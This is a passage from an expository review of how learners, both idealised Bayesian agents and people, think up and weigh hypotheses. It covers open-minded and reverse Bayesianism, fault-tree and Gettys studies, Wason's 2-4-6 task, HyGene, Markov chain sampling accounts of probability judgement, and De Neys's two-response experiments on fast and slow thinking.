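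The procedure works well on the number example. Before "powers of two" is proposed, the conditional priors of "even numbers" and "all numbers" are 0.56 and 0.44. If the player gives "powers of two" a prior of 0.1 in hindsight, the others shrink to 0.5 and 0.4. After the four examples, the probability of "powers of two" is 99.9%, the same as if it had been included from the start. But someone still has to think of the hypothesis, and Wenmackers and Romeijn treat the decision to look for a new theory as outside their model.

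Earman worried that each new theory would have to take its prior from the probability that earlier theories had left over, so that later theories would have almost no chance. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this problem by giving the reserve no definite size, so it cannot run out. If the reserve does have a definite size, data can still partly make up for a small prior. Even with a prior of 1 in 10,000, "powers of two" would become about as probable as "even numbers" after four examples.

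*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that crediting a new hypothesis with old data loses an important guarantee of ordinary Bayesian learning, that the learner's predictions will eventually agree with those of the true hypothesis. The danger is that the learner can keep inventing false hypotheses to fit past data. In the Number Game, "exactly 2, 8, 16 and 64" makes the four examples five times as probable as "powers of two" does, and the player could invent a similar rule after each new example.

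The paper repairs the method by giving a new hypothesis no advantage from data that came before it. If "powers of two" is proposed after four examples with a probability of 10%, it rises to about 49% after one more power of two, 89% after two and 98% after three. "Exactly 2, 8, 16 and 64" drops to zero as soon as 32 appears. The repaired method is slower because the four examples that prompted the player to think of "powers of two" no longer count in its favour.

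### Reverse Bayesianism and its critics

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) propose that when people become aware of new possibilities, which theorists call awareness growth, the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. They derive this rule from assumptions about how people choose between options.

Once the list includes "powers of two", the rule gives the right result. The probability of "even numbers" falls from 95% to about 0.1%, and that of "all numbers" falls from 5% to about 0.005%. Both fall by about the same factor, so "even numbers" is still about twenty times as probable as "all numbers".

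Steele and Stefánsson argue that becoming aware of a new hypothesis can change the relative probabilities of those you had already considered. In one of their examples, your partner claims to be working late, but that evening you see your partner going into your best friend's home. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, which you had not considered. This makes an affair less probable relative to friendship, although you had already considered both.

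A similar case can arise in the Number Game. The player has assumed that the program picks its examples from the concept, but then thinks of another possibility: the program might pick numbers at random from 1 to 100 and report those that fit the concept. In that case, four accepted even numbers are no more probable under "even numbers" than under "all numbers". If the player considers the two ways of picking equally probable, the odds of "even numbers" against "all numbers" fall from 20 to 1 to about 11 to 1.

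A defender of the rule could say that the old hypothesis was really "even numbers, with examples picked from the concept". The odds of this against the matching version of "all numbers" are still 20 to 1. Wenmackers and Romeijn define a hypothesis by the probabilities it gives to the data, so their version of the rule still holds in this example. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may hold in such restricted settings, but they consider it ad hoc to say that a belief such as "they are having an affair" becomes a different belief whenever a new explanation comes to mind.

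Another defence divides the change into two steps, in which the person first becomes aware of the new possibility, with all ratios intact, and then learns something from it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing in the second step counts as learning. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, but argues that theorists need an account of how a person's set of possibilities changes before they can say which probabilities should carry over. The ratio rule works when a learner adds another hypothesis of the same kind, but fails when the new idea changes how the old hypotheses relate to the data.

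### What a limited learner can reasonably believe

A learner who knows it may not have thought of every hypothesis can still rely on comparisons between the ones it has. Salmon proposed judging theories only by the ratio of their posterior probabilities, because the term for the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of them is true, then cancels out. Given the player's assumptions about how the program picks numbers, "even numbers" is twenty times as probable as "all numbers", whatever other rules exist.

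Comparing the proposed hypotheses may not be enough to act on. One of Salmon's examples is Galileo's observation that Venus has phases like the Moon. The phases were certain under Copernicus's theory, in which the planets circle the Sun, and impossible under Ptolemy's, in which everything circles the Earth. They were also certain under the astronomer Tycho Brahe's system, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Someone who compared only Copernicus and Ptolemy would have had a decisive result for Copernicus but no good reason to believe that the Earth moves.

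Barnard also pointed out that a probability of one third that a penny is fair means different things depending on which alternatives were considered. The statistician Egon Pearson remarked that people start out knowing that their probabilities are conditional, but "when you come to the answer you forget about it". A learner that has considered only two quick guesses should not treat its 95% probability like the 95% of a learner that has searched thousands of rules.

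Experience can supply a rough correction. Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin in which the probability of the catch-all depends on how often the agent has overlooked possibilities before. Suppose the right concept was missing from the player's candidates in three of the last ten games. The player can then multiply 95% by 0.7 and believe "even numbers" with a probability of about 67%. The player can say only that the probability that the rule includes 10 is between 70% and 100%, since an unknown rule might or might not include it. These estimates are far better than certainty but still much too high for these examples, because the correction depends on past games and not on how well the present candidates fit.

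### Poor fit as a signal to search again

The inspector thought of contaminated strips because her result was improbable under both of her hypotheses. Wenmackers and Romeijn write that new theories typically arise this way, when the evidence is very improbable under every current hypothesis and more probable evidence had seemed possible. In her case, five clean dishes would have been about a thousand times as probable as five infected ones, even if the kitchen was careless.

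The second condition fails in the Number Game. Under "even numbers", the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 have a likelihood of 0.00000016, but so does every other sequence of four even numbers, so the low likelihood is not evidence that the player has missed a rule.

The player can look for other signs that the examples are untypical. Four random even numbers would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries, but the player can check this only with powers of two already in mind. The player can notice without thinking of a new rule that three of the four examples are 16 or less. This happens in about 1.4% of random samples of four even numbers, which is a reason to look for a rule that makes small numbers more likely. However, the player chose this feature after seeing the examples, and almost any four numbers have something unusual about them, so such a check will often raise a false alarm.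 If another minute of thought takes little effort, the player can accept many false alarms to catch the few cases where they really had missed a rule.

Uncertainty is a less useful signal. Dasgupta and colleagues cite a study in which people generated more hypotheses when they were more uncertain. This helps when several candidates are about equally likely, but a player who is 95% sure of "even numbers" has little uncertainty to prompt a search for alternatives.

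The clearest signal that the right hypothesis is missing from the list is an example that no candidate allows. If a player is considering only "even numbers" and "multiples of four" and the program accepts 17, both weights fall to zero and the player has to look further. A player who keeps "all numbers" on the list never gets this signal from accepted numbers, because that hypothesis fits them all. If the player can also ask about numbers, the most useful question for detecting a missing hypothesis is one whose answer seems certain. Someone who considers only "even numbers" and "all numbers" expects the program to accept 10 and so sees no point in asking, but a rejection would show that both candidates are wrong.

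## Experiments on how people think up and judge hypotheses

People judge listed hypotheses well but make systematic errors when they have to think of their own. Dasgupta and colleagues say that people judge listed hypotheses well only in the kinds of problems they deal with in everyday life, such as predicting how long an ordinary event will last or finding an object in an image. When people reason consciously about randomness or rare events, their answers differ strikingly from the Bayesian ideal.

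Much of the contrast comes from comparing separate studies that also differ in other ways, but a few experiments compare the two situations directly. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), undergraduates who only had to judge a rule consistently looked for evidence against it, but changed strategy when they also had to come up with the rule. The direction of reasoning also matters. In *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, medical professionals and students neglected other possible causes when reasoning from a cause to its effect, but not when reasoning from an effect to its cause. Finding a rule from examples is closer to the second case, so people may think of some alternatives there, though this doesn't tell us how many they miss.

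### Causes that people leave out

A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, a 1978 study reprinted in 2012, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a tree of reasons why a car won't start. Its main branches included a defective ignition system, a defective fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". One group of mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and divided them among seven branches. Another group did the same with three of those branches removed. The second group should have put the missing causes under "all other problems", but that category grew by only about half the right amount.

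People also judged a cause to be more important when *Fault Trees* presented it as two branches, although splitting a cause doesn't make it more common.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) considered three explanations for why people fail to make up for missing branches in a fault tree. The omitted causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure what "all other problems" covers, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Only the first is a limit on people's ability to think up hypotheses, and the last can be quite reasonable. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not fully adjust for the missing branches.

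### How many hypotheses come to mind

To measure which hypotheses people miss, a researcher needs a task with known probabilities. The psychologist Charles Gettys and his group at the University of Oklahoma told people a few of the courses a student had taken and asked what the student might be majoring in. The group could get the probability of each major, for any combination of courses, from the university's 166,858 enrolment records.

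In a 1979 study, Gettys and Stanley Fisher found that people most often thought of new hypotheses when new data contradicted the ones they already had. They seemed to add a hypothesis only if it was a close competitor of the best one so far, and did not try to list every possible one. This is a form of satisficing in which the standard for a new hypothesis depends on the best one already found.

In *Hypothesis Generation*, Gettys, Manning and colleagues (1980) summarised three years of further experiments. For one set of problems, they treated the three most plausible hypotheses as the minimum for an adequate answer. Only 19.9% of people produced all three, about half produced two, and 92% produced at least one. The researchers picked the three hypotheses by their own judgement, but they found similar gaps when they used the enrolment records as the standard.

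They also studied how a hypothesis comes to mind. Their data fitted a model in which people retrieve a hypothesis from memory using only two or three of the available facts, then check it against the rest. To test this, they showed people hypotheses that did not fit the facts and asked which had crossed their minds. From the answers they estimated that people thought of an average of 1.83 unsuitable hypotheses before finding one that fitted. Checking was faster than retrieving. Each extra fact added 1.8 seconds when people had to produce a hypothesis and 0.7 seconds when they only had to check one. These results are close to the two-stage account, although the check only tests consistency and does not give each hypothesis a weight.

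People were also too sure of their lists. In a study of car repair, expert mechanics suggested an average of 3.36 causes per fault, and students who knew something about cars suggested 3.43. Pooling everyone's suggestions gave an average of 17.8 possible causes per fault. When the researchers combined the probabilities that people had given to their own lists and assigned them to the pooled list, the total was 5.04 instead of 1.

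Gettys and colleagues traced part of this overconfidence to hypotheses that people had not thought of. Some participants had to list further possibilities before judging, and others saw examples on a screen. Both groups overestimated less. Reminding people of alternatives should not have helped if they were simply bad at handling probabilities.

One person's list had a 33.5% chance of containing the student's real major. The chance rose to 42.7% when four people discussed the problem, and to 54.0% when four people worked alone and their lists were combined. Conversation apparently stopped people from suggesting ideas they would have had by themselves.

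A hypothesis suggested by someone else can also change which ones people think of next. People read that visitors spend only a short time in a certain place, which smells unusual and opens only during business hours. Those who first considered a bakery went on to think of restaurants and flower shops, while those who first considered a dump thought of chemical plants and public toilets. The effect almost disappeared when people were asked to find a hypothesis that fitted the facts for a different reason and managed to find one.

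In another experiment, a computer suggested majors from a pool that other people had produced. Without the suggestions, students' lists had a 47.7% chance of including the right major, and professional course advisers' lists had a 50.6% chance. With them, the chances rose to 57.0% and 60.3%, still well below the 88.9% for a list of every reasonably likely major. People could therefore recognise some good hypotheses they had not thought of. They also left out others that the computer could have suggested, either not choosing them or never seeing them, so failing to think of hypotheses does not explain the whole shortfall.

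According to *Determinants of Diagnostic Hypothesis Generation*, the diagnoses that physicians thought of, and the order in which they thought of them, depended on how common each illness was, how much of the case pointed to it, and what similar cases they had seen before. Their proposals therefore reflected something like a prior and a likelihood before they began any deliberate weighing.

### Testing a rule with 2, 4, 6

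Once people have thought of a rule, they have to test it. In 1960 Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set followed the rule. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", but many students thought of something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two, tried sets like 8, 10 and 12, and got a yes each time. Only six announced the right rule without announcing a wrong one first.

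Wason took this as a failure to look for evidence against one's ideas. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued instead that the students were using a positive test strategy, which means asking about cases that should get a yes if the hypothesis is true. Such a test can refute a hypothesis. If the real rule had been "even numbers below ten", the first try of 8, 10 and 12 would have got a no. Positive tests couldn't refute the students' rule in Wason's task because the real rule included every case that their narrower rule allowed, so the answer was always yes.

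Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, worked out when the strategy is a good one. If 32 rules are equally plausible, the best question is one to which half of them predict yes, because either answer leaves 16. But most rules people consider are sparse, meaning they cover only a minority of possible cases. A number chosen at random might fit just three of the 32 rules, so the answer will probably be no, and on average about 26.6 rules will remain.

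A learner who cannot bring all 32 rules to mind can still do a little better by picking a number that fits the rule they are thinking of. If the number they pick then fits four rules instead of three, an average of 25 rules remain after the test. If they have several rules in mind and pick a number that fits many of them, raising the total to eight, an average of 20 remain. Positive tests therefore help more when the learner can hold more rules in mind. A learner who has every remaining rule in mind does best by picking a number that fits half of them.

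This result assumes that the rules the learner has in mind are a roughly random selection of the plausible ones. In Wason's task they were not, because the first three numbers suggested only rules that were too narrow. Navarro and Perfors cite some experiments in which considering several hypotheses helped, some in which it did not, and some in which the effect depended on the circumstances.

Navarro and Perfors also offered a reason why people's hypotheses are sparse. The members of a good category are more like each other than like things outside it. They therefore scored each category by the average similarity among its members minus the average similarity between members and non-members. If similarities between objects vary at random, small categories score very well or very badly, because their scores average over few pairs, while large ones score close to zero. In a world of ten objects,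 the scores of two-member categories vary more than three times as widely as those of eight-member categories. A learner who remembers only the best categories will therefore mostly remember small ones. For example, among the numbers from 0 to 9, the numbers 2, 4 and 6 make a good category, but the other seven do not.

### Memory as the generator

HyGene is the best-known model that treats memory as the source of hypotheses. Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues (2008), in *Diagnostic hypothesis generation and human judgment*, designed it to cover doctors looking for a disease, auditors looking for an accounting error and ordinary people explaining what they see. It has three principles. What a person observes prompts the retrieval of hypotheses from long-term memory. Working memory limits how many of these the person can consider at once. The person then judges the probability of a hypothesis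 by comparing it with the others in working memory:

judged probability = support for the hypothesis ÷ (support for the hypothesis + support for the alternatives considered)

Suppose a patient's symptoms give bronchitis a support of 4, asthma 3, emphysema 2 and pneumonia 1. A doctor who considers all four should give bronchitis 40%. A doctor who compares each illness only with its strongest rival will give bronchitis 57%, asthma 43%, emphysema 33% and pneumonia 20%, which add up to 153%. If the doctor compares each illness with its two strongest rivals, the total falls to about 113%. Psychologists call this pattern, in which the judged probability of a whole is lower than the sum of the judged probabilities of its parts, subadditivity.

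HyGene therefore predicts that people with a larger working memory, or more time, will consider more alternatives and give lower probabilities. Michael Dougherty and Jennifer Hunter found both patterns in 2003. Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues tested the idea in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment* (2011) by giving people a second task. In two experiments, people did the second task while making their judgements, and subadditivity increased, as HyGene predicts.

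In a third experiment, people did the second task while still learning the information they would later base their judgements on. Their later judgements were higher, contrary to HyGene's prediction, and the number of hypotheses they generated accounted for the entire effect. This supports the general idea that people with fewer alternatives in mind are more confident, but not HyGene's account of how poor learning affects memory.

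A model based on memory also cannot easily explain how people think up new hypotheses. In many problems, the possible hypotheses are combinations nobody has seen before, such as two unrelated diseases in one patient. Dasgupta and colleagues proposed that people build such hypotheses while they search, moving from one possibility to another as in Markov chain Monte Carlo.

### How a short Markov chain produces biases

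In Dasgupta and colleagues' model, people judge a hypothesis's probability by the share of their search they spend on it, so after a short search their answers depend on where the search began. The wording of a question can set that starting point.

Suppose a patient has one of four illnesses. Food poisoning and a cold each have a probability of 45%, and stomach cancer and lung cancer each have 5%. The chance of a stomach illness is therefore 50%. At each step, the person making the diagnosis considers one of the other three illnesses at random and accepts or rejects it by the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

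Someone asked about "food poisoning or any other stomach illness" starts with food poisoning. They always accept a proposed move to a cold, but accept a proposed move to either cancer only one time in nine. After one step, they have a 63% chance of still thinking of a stomach illness. Someone asked about "stomach cancer or any other stomach illness" starts with stomach cancer. They accept any proposed move, because every alternative is at least as probable, and two of the three alternatives are not stomach illnesses. After one step, they have a 33% chance of thinking of a stomach illness. If the question names no example, the person starts with a hypothesis drawn at random in proportion to the four probabilities, and the chance is 50% on average.

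| Steps in the search | Question names food poisoning | Question names no example | Question names stomach cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 56% | 50% | 46% |
| 10 | 52% | 50% | 49% |

Each figure is the average share of steps after the starting point that the person spends on stomach illnesses. All three questions have the same correct answer, and the differences shrink as the search gets longer.

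Naming a typical example of a hypothesis raises the judged probability of that hypothesis. This is another form of subadditivity, found by comparing two wordings of one question rather than by adding up separate judgements. Naming an untypical example lowers the judged probability, an effect called superadditivity. HyGene can explain the first effect, since naming an example ensures that the person thinks of it. It cannot explain the second, because in HyGene an extra example can only add support.

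A short search can explain anchoring if we also assume that people mostly consider possibilities close to their current one. In a 1974 study by Amos Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who had seen 10 gave lower estimates. If people search only nearby possibilities, a short search that starts near 10 will not get far enough away. Dasgupta and colleagues simulated the same effect with diseases. Searches that began with a stomach illness gave too much probability to that illness and to other stomach illnesses.

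The same mechanism can explain several odder findings. People sometimes think an outcome is less likely after they learn of weak evidence for it. In the model, hearing that a patient's grandmother had stomach cancer starts the search at an improbable illness, and the search soon moves away from it. People also think a hypothesis is more likely when they see implausible alternatives to it. In the model, the search then starts at a poor alternative and soon leaves the alternatives.

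In 1994 Derek Koehler found that people gave lower probabilities to hypotheses they had produced themselves than other people did when given the same hypotheses. In the model, this happens because people who find a good hypothesis have already considered others, while people who are given it start there, reject most proposals and so consider few alternatives.

Gettys and colleagues had found what looks like the opposite, that people who produced their own hypotheses were more overconfident than people who received a list. But Koehler showed a second group exactly what the first had produced, whereas Gettys and colleagues wrote the list themselves and compared both groups' judgments with the enrolment records. People who produced their own hypotheses may have already listed most of the plausible majors they could think of, leaving few alternatives to weigh against them.

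### Four experiments on hidden objects

Dasgupta and colleagues tested how giving examples affects people's probability estimates. Participants imagined a friend looking at a scene and naming one object in it, such as a pillow. They then estimated, from 0 to 100, the probability that the scene also contained an object whose name began with a certain letter. Some questions gave no examples, while others listed a few and then added any other object with the same first letter. For the letter A, the examples were either typical, such as an armchair and an alarm clock, or untypical, such as an arch and an airplane. The researchers worked out which objects tend to occur together from a collection of scenes whose objects people had labelled.

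| Experiment | People | What changed | Typical examples raised estimates | Untypical examples lowered estimates | Samples in the best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 20 seconds for each question | Yes | Yes | 230 |
| 2 | 180 | The same examples with two different scenes | No | Yes | 230 |
| 3 | 62 | 5 seconds, with extra pay for speed | Yes, and more so in faster answers | Yes, but not more so in faster answers | 170 |
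| 4 | 69 | Three digits to remember during each question | Yes, but no more than in experiment 1 | Yes, and more than in experiment 1 | 110 |

The second experiment showed that the effect depends on how well the examples fit the scene. When the friend had seen a sink, people gave lower estimates for objects beginning with C if the question mentioned a cabin and a crosswalk than if it mentioned a cup and a coffee maker. When the friend had seen a road, the order reversed. Differences in how easily the words come to mind cannot explain this reversal, because the words were the same for both scenes.

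The model's predictions for the second experiment correlated 0.96 with people's average estimates. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the researchers fitted the model to the first two experiments together and the second had only six averages to predict.

The third and fourth experiments only partly supported the prediction that fewer samples make both effects stronger. Only the effect of typical examples grew among the faster answers in the third experiment, and only the effect of untypical examples grew when people had digits to remember. Dasgupta and colleagues concluded that superadditivity increases under time pressure and load, but their comparison of fast and slow answers shows no increase under time pressure.

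The best-fitting number of samples fell from 230 to 170 and then 110, as the theory requires. But the researchers also fitted the number of hidden objects that people were assumed to imagine, which fell from six to three and then two, so some of the drop in samples may come from people imagining simpler scenes. The sample counts are higher than "one or a few" because a search can visit the same hypothesis many times. Dasgupta and colleagues estimate that the number of different hypotheses is about the same as in earlier studies.

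The fitted model considers every possible object with equal probability, so the experiments do not test the assumption behind anchoring, that people search near their current idea. An earlier study by Steven Sloman and colleagues found superadditivity but no reliable subadditivity. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that the time limit in their experiments explains the difference, since subadditivity may disappear when people can think for longer.

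### Guesses that behave like samples

If people answer from a few samples, the same person should give different answers on different occasions, and the average of those answers should be better than any one of them. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them to guess again either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. Averaging in an immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as averaging in another person's guess, and averaging in one made three weeks later helped about a third as much.

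Someone who worked out one best answer from everything they knew would gain nothing from a second guess. The results also suggest that guesses made close together are not independent. Dasgupta and colleagues reproduced the pattern by having each simulated person start a new search from the last hypothesis of the previous search. But averaging two guesses would also reduce random errors in turning a belief into a number, so the benefit of guessing twice does not prove that people are sampling.

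Studies of young children come closer to separating how people think up hypotheses from how they judge them. *Rational Randomness*, by Bonawitz, Gopnik and colleagues, describes experiments with a toy that lit up when a coloured chip fell into it. An experimenter put 20 red and 5 blue chips into a bag, knocked it over so that a chip fell into the toy out of sight, and asked the child what colour the chip was. The children said red 70% of the time, close to the 80% chance that it was red. When children guessed again, their guesses depended less on one another if a week had passed than if they guessed again straight away.

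With three colours, children said red 72% of the time when the chance of red was 82%, and 53% of the time when it was 64%. Always saying red would have made them right more often. Bonawitz and colleagues considered whether the children were trying to give the best answer and sometimes making mistakes, but argued that such mistakes should not depend on the proportions. This rules out a constant rate of mistakes, but a child who makes more mistakes when the options are close would give similar answers without sampling.

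To check whether the children were only repeating the colour they had seen most often, the researchers used two bags, one with 14 red and 6 blue chips and the other with 2 blue chips. A chip then fell out of a bag chosen at random. Red made up 64% of all the chips, but the chance of a red chip falling out was only 35%. The children said red 32% of the time, so they had taken into account how the chip was chosen and not just counted colours.

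In another task, a red block activated a machine five times out of six, a green one three times and a blue one once. Children then saw a block that had lost its colour and guessed its colour again each time the experimenter tried it on the machine. Bonawitz and colleagues compared two ways children might do this. They might draw a new guess from the posterior every time. Or they might use win-stay, lose-shift, keeping the current guess with a probability equal to the likelihood of the latest result under that guess, and otherwise drawing a new one.

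After the block has activated the machine once, Bayes' rule gives red 56%, green 33% and blue 11%. Across a large group, both methods produce exactly these proportions, but they differ in what one child does. A child who guessed red beforehand will say red again 56% of the time with fresh draws, but 93% of the time with win-stay, lose-shift. The children's actual changes of mind fitted win-stay, lose-shift better. This method needs only one hypothesis at a time, so a group can look Bayesian although no member keeps track of several possibilities. The learner must still occasionally draw from the full posterior, which is easy with three colours but hard with thousands of rules.

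Bonawitz and colleagues also describe early work on magnets in which preschool children had to come up with their own hypotheses. The children started with many ideas about which blocks would attract each other. After seeing ambiguous evidence, they favoured the two simplest theories that fitted it, and after one decisive trial they moved to the right one. A computer search that randomly changed its current theory followed the same course.

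### Options that come to mind and options that people choose

Adam Morris, Jonathan Phillips and colleagues (2021) studied a related division, between thinking up possible actions and choosing among them. *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation* reports nine experiments with 3,972 people. The options that came to mind were those that had been valuable in the past, even when that value was irrelevant to the present problem. People then chose among these few options by working out which one suited the present situation. For example, someone cooking for a vegetarian may first think of several favourite dishes and then reject those that contain meat.

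This is strong evidence that people can use different information to produce candidates and to judge them. In importance sampling terms, the generator has a fixed proposal distribution learned from earlier problems, and the evaluator uses the current distribution. This does not show that people produce hypotheses in the same way, since an action can have a value from past use while a new rule may have no history.

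### Where memory and sampling models disagree

In both HyGene and the Markov chain model, people consider too few hypotheses, and more time or attention should help. The models differ on what happens after a hypothesis comes to mind. In HyGene, the facts prompt hypotheses from memory regardless of what the person is already considering. In the Markov chain model, people are less likely to keep searching when their current hypothesis is good than when it is poor.

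| Finding | HyGene | Short Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a typical example raises the estimate | Predicts it | Predicts it |
| Naming an untypical example lowers the estimate | Predicts no fall | Predicts it |
| A person's successive guesses resemble each other | Does not follow from the model | Predicts it |
| Poor attention while learning changes later judgements | Makes a prediction, which failed | Makes no prediction |

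When Koehler showed people all the alternatives, those who received a hypothesis no longer gave it a higher probability than those who produced it did. The Markov chain model explains this, because a search among a few listed hypotheses soon reaches them all. A model that gives each named hypothesis an extra sample, as importance sampling does, would still predict a difference.

Later research supports the idea that people revise their current hypothesis. In *Algorithms of adaptation in inductive inference*, Jan-Philipp Fränken, Nikos Theodoropoulos and Neil Bramley (2022) asked people to guess a hidden rule by running small experiments. Participants then gathered more evidence or saw someone else's, and guessed again. Their new guesses kept particular features of the old ones. A model that makes small changes to the current guess described the new guesses better than a range of alternatives.

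Other work weakens the link between subadditivity and missing hypotheses. In *The Bayesian sampler* (2020), Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater suggested that people know a small sample can mislead and adjust for it. In the simplest adjustment, a person adds one imaginary sample for the hypothesis and one against it, so someone whose two samples both favour a hypothesis reports 75% instead of 100%.

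Suppose four causes each have a probability of 25%, and a person judges each from two samples with this adjustment. The average estimate is 37.5%, so the four estimates add up to 150%, even though the person has considered all four causes. That total is about the same as for the doctor who compares each illness with only one rival. In two experiments, the adjusted-sampling model predicted people's average judgements better than a rival model in which errors come from random noise, but the comparison for individuals depended on how many samples the researchers assumed.

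Estimates that add up to more than 100% are therefore weak evidence that people have failed to think of something. The studies that reminded people of alternatives, or showed them hypotheses they had missed, are better evidence because they changed which hypotheses people had in mind and measured the effect. But they don't show whether the missing hypotheses were absent from memory or stored there but not retrieved.

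## Whether proposing and checking are separate processes in the mind

Ellis's model separates proposing from checking. The evaluator scores a concept the same way wherever it came from, and scoring one set of concepts does not change what the generator will propose in the next game. Such a model could predict people's average ratings well even if the mind proposed and checked in a single process. Gettys and colleagues found that people check a hypothesis faster than they retrieve one, but a single kind of thinking could still do both.

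### Quick answers that already reflect the odds

If fast thinking only proposes and slow thinking does the weighing, an answer that depends on weighing should take some slow thinking. Older studies seemed to confirm this, since people who solved reasoning puzzles took longer than people who got them wrong, and people with a two-second limit made more mistakes. But Bago and De Neys (2017) pointed out in *Fast logic?* that neither result shows that people who solved the puzzles first thought of the wrong answer and then corrected it. They may have reasoned slowly from the start.

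The psychologist Valerie Thompson and her colleagues had devised the two-response method to find out. People see a problem and give the first answer that comes to mind, then see it again and take as long as they like over a final answer. Bago and De Neys made slow thinking harder during the first answer by setting a limit of three seconds, roughly the time another group needed just to read the problem and click, and by having people memorise a pattern of four dots in a grid. They ran four experiments, each with about 100 people. One only told people to answer quickly, one added the time limit, one added the dots, and one added both.

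In one kind of problem, a description conflicts with the sizes of two groups. Suppose 995 IT technicians and five professional boxers attend an event, and someone picked at random is described as "strong". Most people say the person is a boxer. There are 199 technicians for every boxer, so strength would have to be 199 times as common among boxers for the two to be equally likely. In the other kind, people judge whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises. In "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers", the conclusion is true but does not follow.

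| First answer, then final answer | Group-size problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right, right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Share of correct final answers that were already correct at first | 74.8% | 87.6% |

Most often, people gave the tempting answer and kept it, which fits Kahneman's account. That account explains success as slow thinking correcting the first answer, but such corrections were rare. Most people who ended up right had been right within seconds, and neither the time limit nor the dots made these early correct answers less common.

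Some of the early correct answers must have been lucky guesses between two options. Bago and De Neys also gave people easier versions of the problems, in which the tempting answer was right, and these allow a rough estimate of how many answers were lucky. If people either guess or follow the temptation, they get easy problems wrong and hard ones right only by guessing, so the two rates should match. On the group-size problems, people's first answers were wrong on about 8% of the easy versions and right on 33% of the hard ones. On the logic problems, the figures were 23% and 46%. Guessing could therefore explain about a quarter of the early successes on the group-size problems and half of those on the logic problems.

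The group-size results show that fast thinking can use something like a prior, although the students who ranked Tom W.'s likely fields of study mostly ignored priors. The results are weaker evidence that fast thinking combines a prior with a likelihood, because someone who always picks the larger group will get every hard problem right without weighing anything.

Better evidence that people register both considerations comes from those who answer wrongly. Many studies have found that they take longer and feel less confident on the hard versions than on the easy ones, although some have found no difference. The psychologist Simon Handley and colleagues asked people only whether a conclusion was believable. People were slower and made more errors when the conclusion's believability conflicted with its logic, even though they had no reason to consider the logic.

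### Competing intuitions

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, uses such results to reject what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that only slow thinking can reach certain answers. He does not deny that slow thinking helps. In one of the largest studies of reasoning errors, limits on people's thinking lowered their accuracy from 62% to 52%, but most of the correct answers remained.

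Exclusivity also makes it hard to explain how people know when to think harder. In Kahneman's account, System 2 steps in when it detects a mistake by System 1. De Neys objects that System 2 must already be running to have an answer that conflicts with System 1's. The two-stage account partly escapes this objection, because people can check an answer without knowing the right one. Someone can reject 10 cents for the ball by adding up the two prices, without working out that the ball costs 5 cents, but something still has to prompt them to do the addition.

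De Neys proposes that both the tempting answer and the correct one can come to mind quickly, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Fast thinking compares them and produces a level of uncertainty:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

Here I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions, and U is the uncertainty. Slow thinking starts when U passes a threshold and stops when U falls back below it. If the threshold is 0.6, a person with intuitions of strength 0.8 and 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.3 and answers at once. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, the uncertainty is 0.8 and the person stops to think. If nothing comes to mind, the uncertainty is 1.

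On De Neys's account, fast thinking compares the strengths of candidate answers before any deliberate checking begins. These strengths need not match posterior probabilities. De Neys thinks they mostly reflect practice, so a familiar wrong answer can be stronger than an unfamiliar right one. The uncertainty formula also depends only on the answers that have come to mind. A player of the Number Game whose one idea is "even numbers", with a strength of 0.9, has an uncertainty of 0.1 and no reason to search further. The account therefore implies that people will rarely notice that they have missed a hypothesis.

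De Neys admits that experiments can't conclusively refute exclusivity. No time limit or memory load marks exactly where slow thinking begins, so a defender can always say that people did a little slow thinking. Stricter limits have usually left the results unchanged, which makes this defence less plausible. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* extends the two-response method to simpler tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a conflicting colour, and in the Flanker task, they respond to a central symbol and ignore its neighbours. In both tasks, people whose final answer was correct had often answered correctly the first time.

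### Checking that defends the first answer

The bat-and-ball puzzle is harder to fit into this account. In the seven studies of *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) again found correct first answers under time pressure and cognitive load. But in *Slower is not always better*, people who answered 5 cents took longer than those who answered 10 cents.

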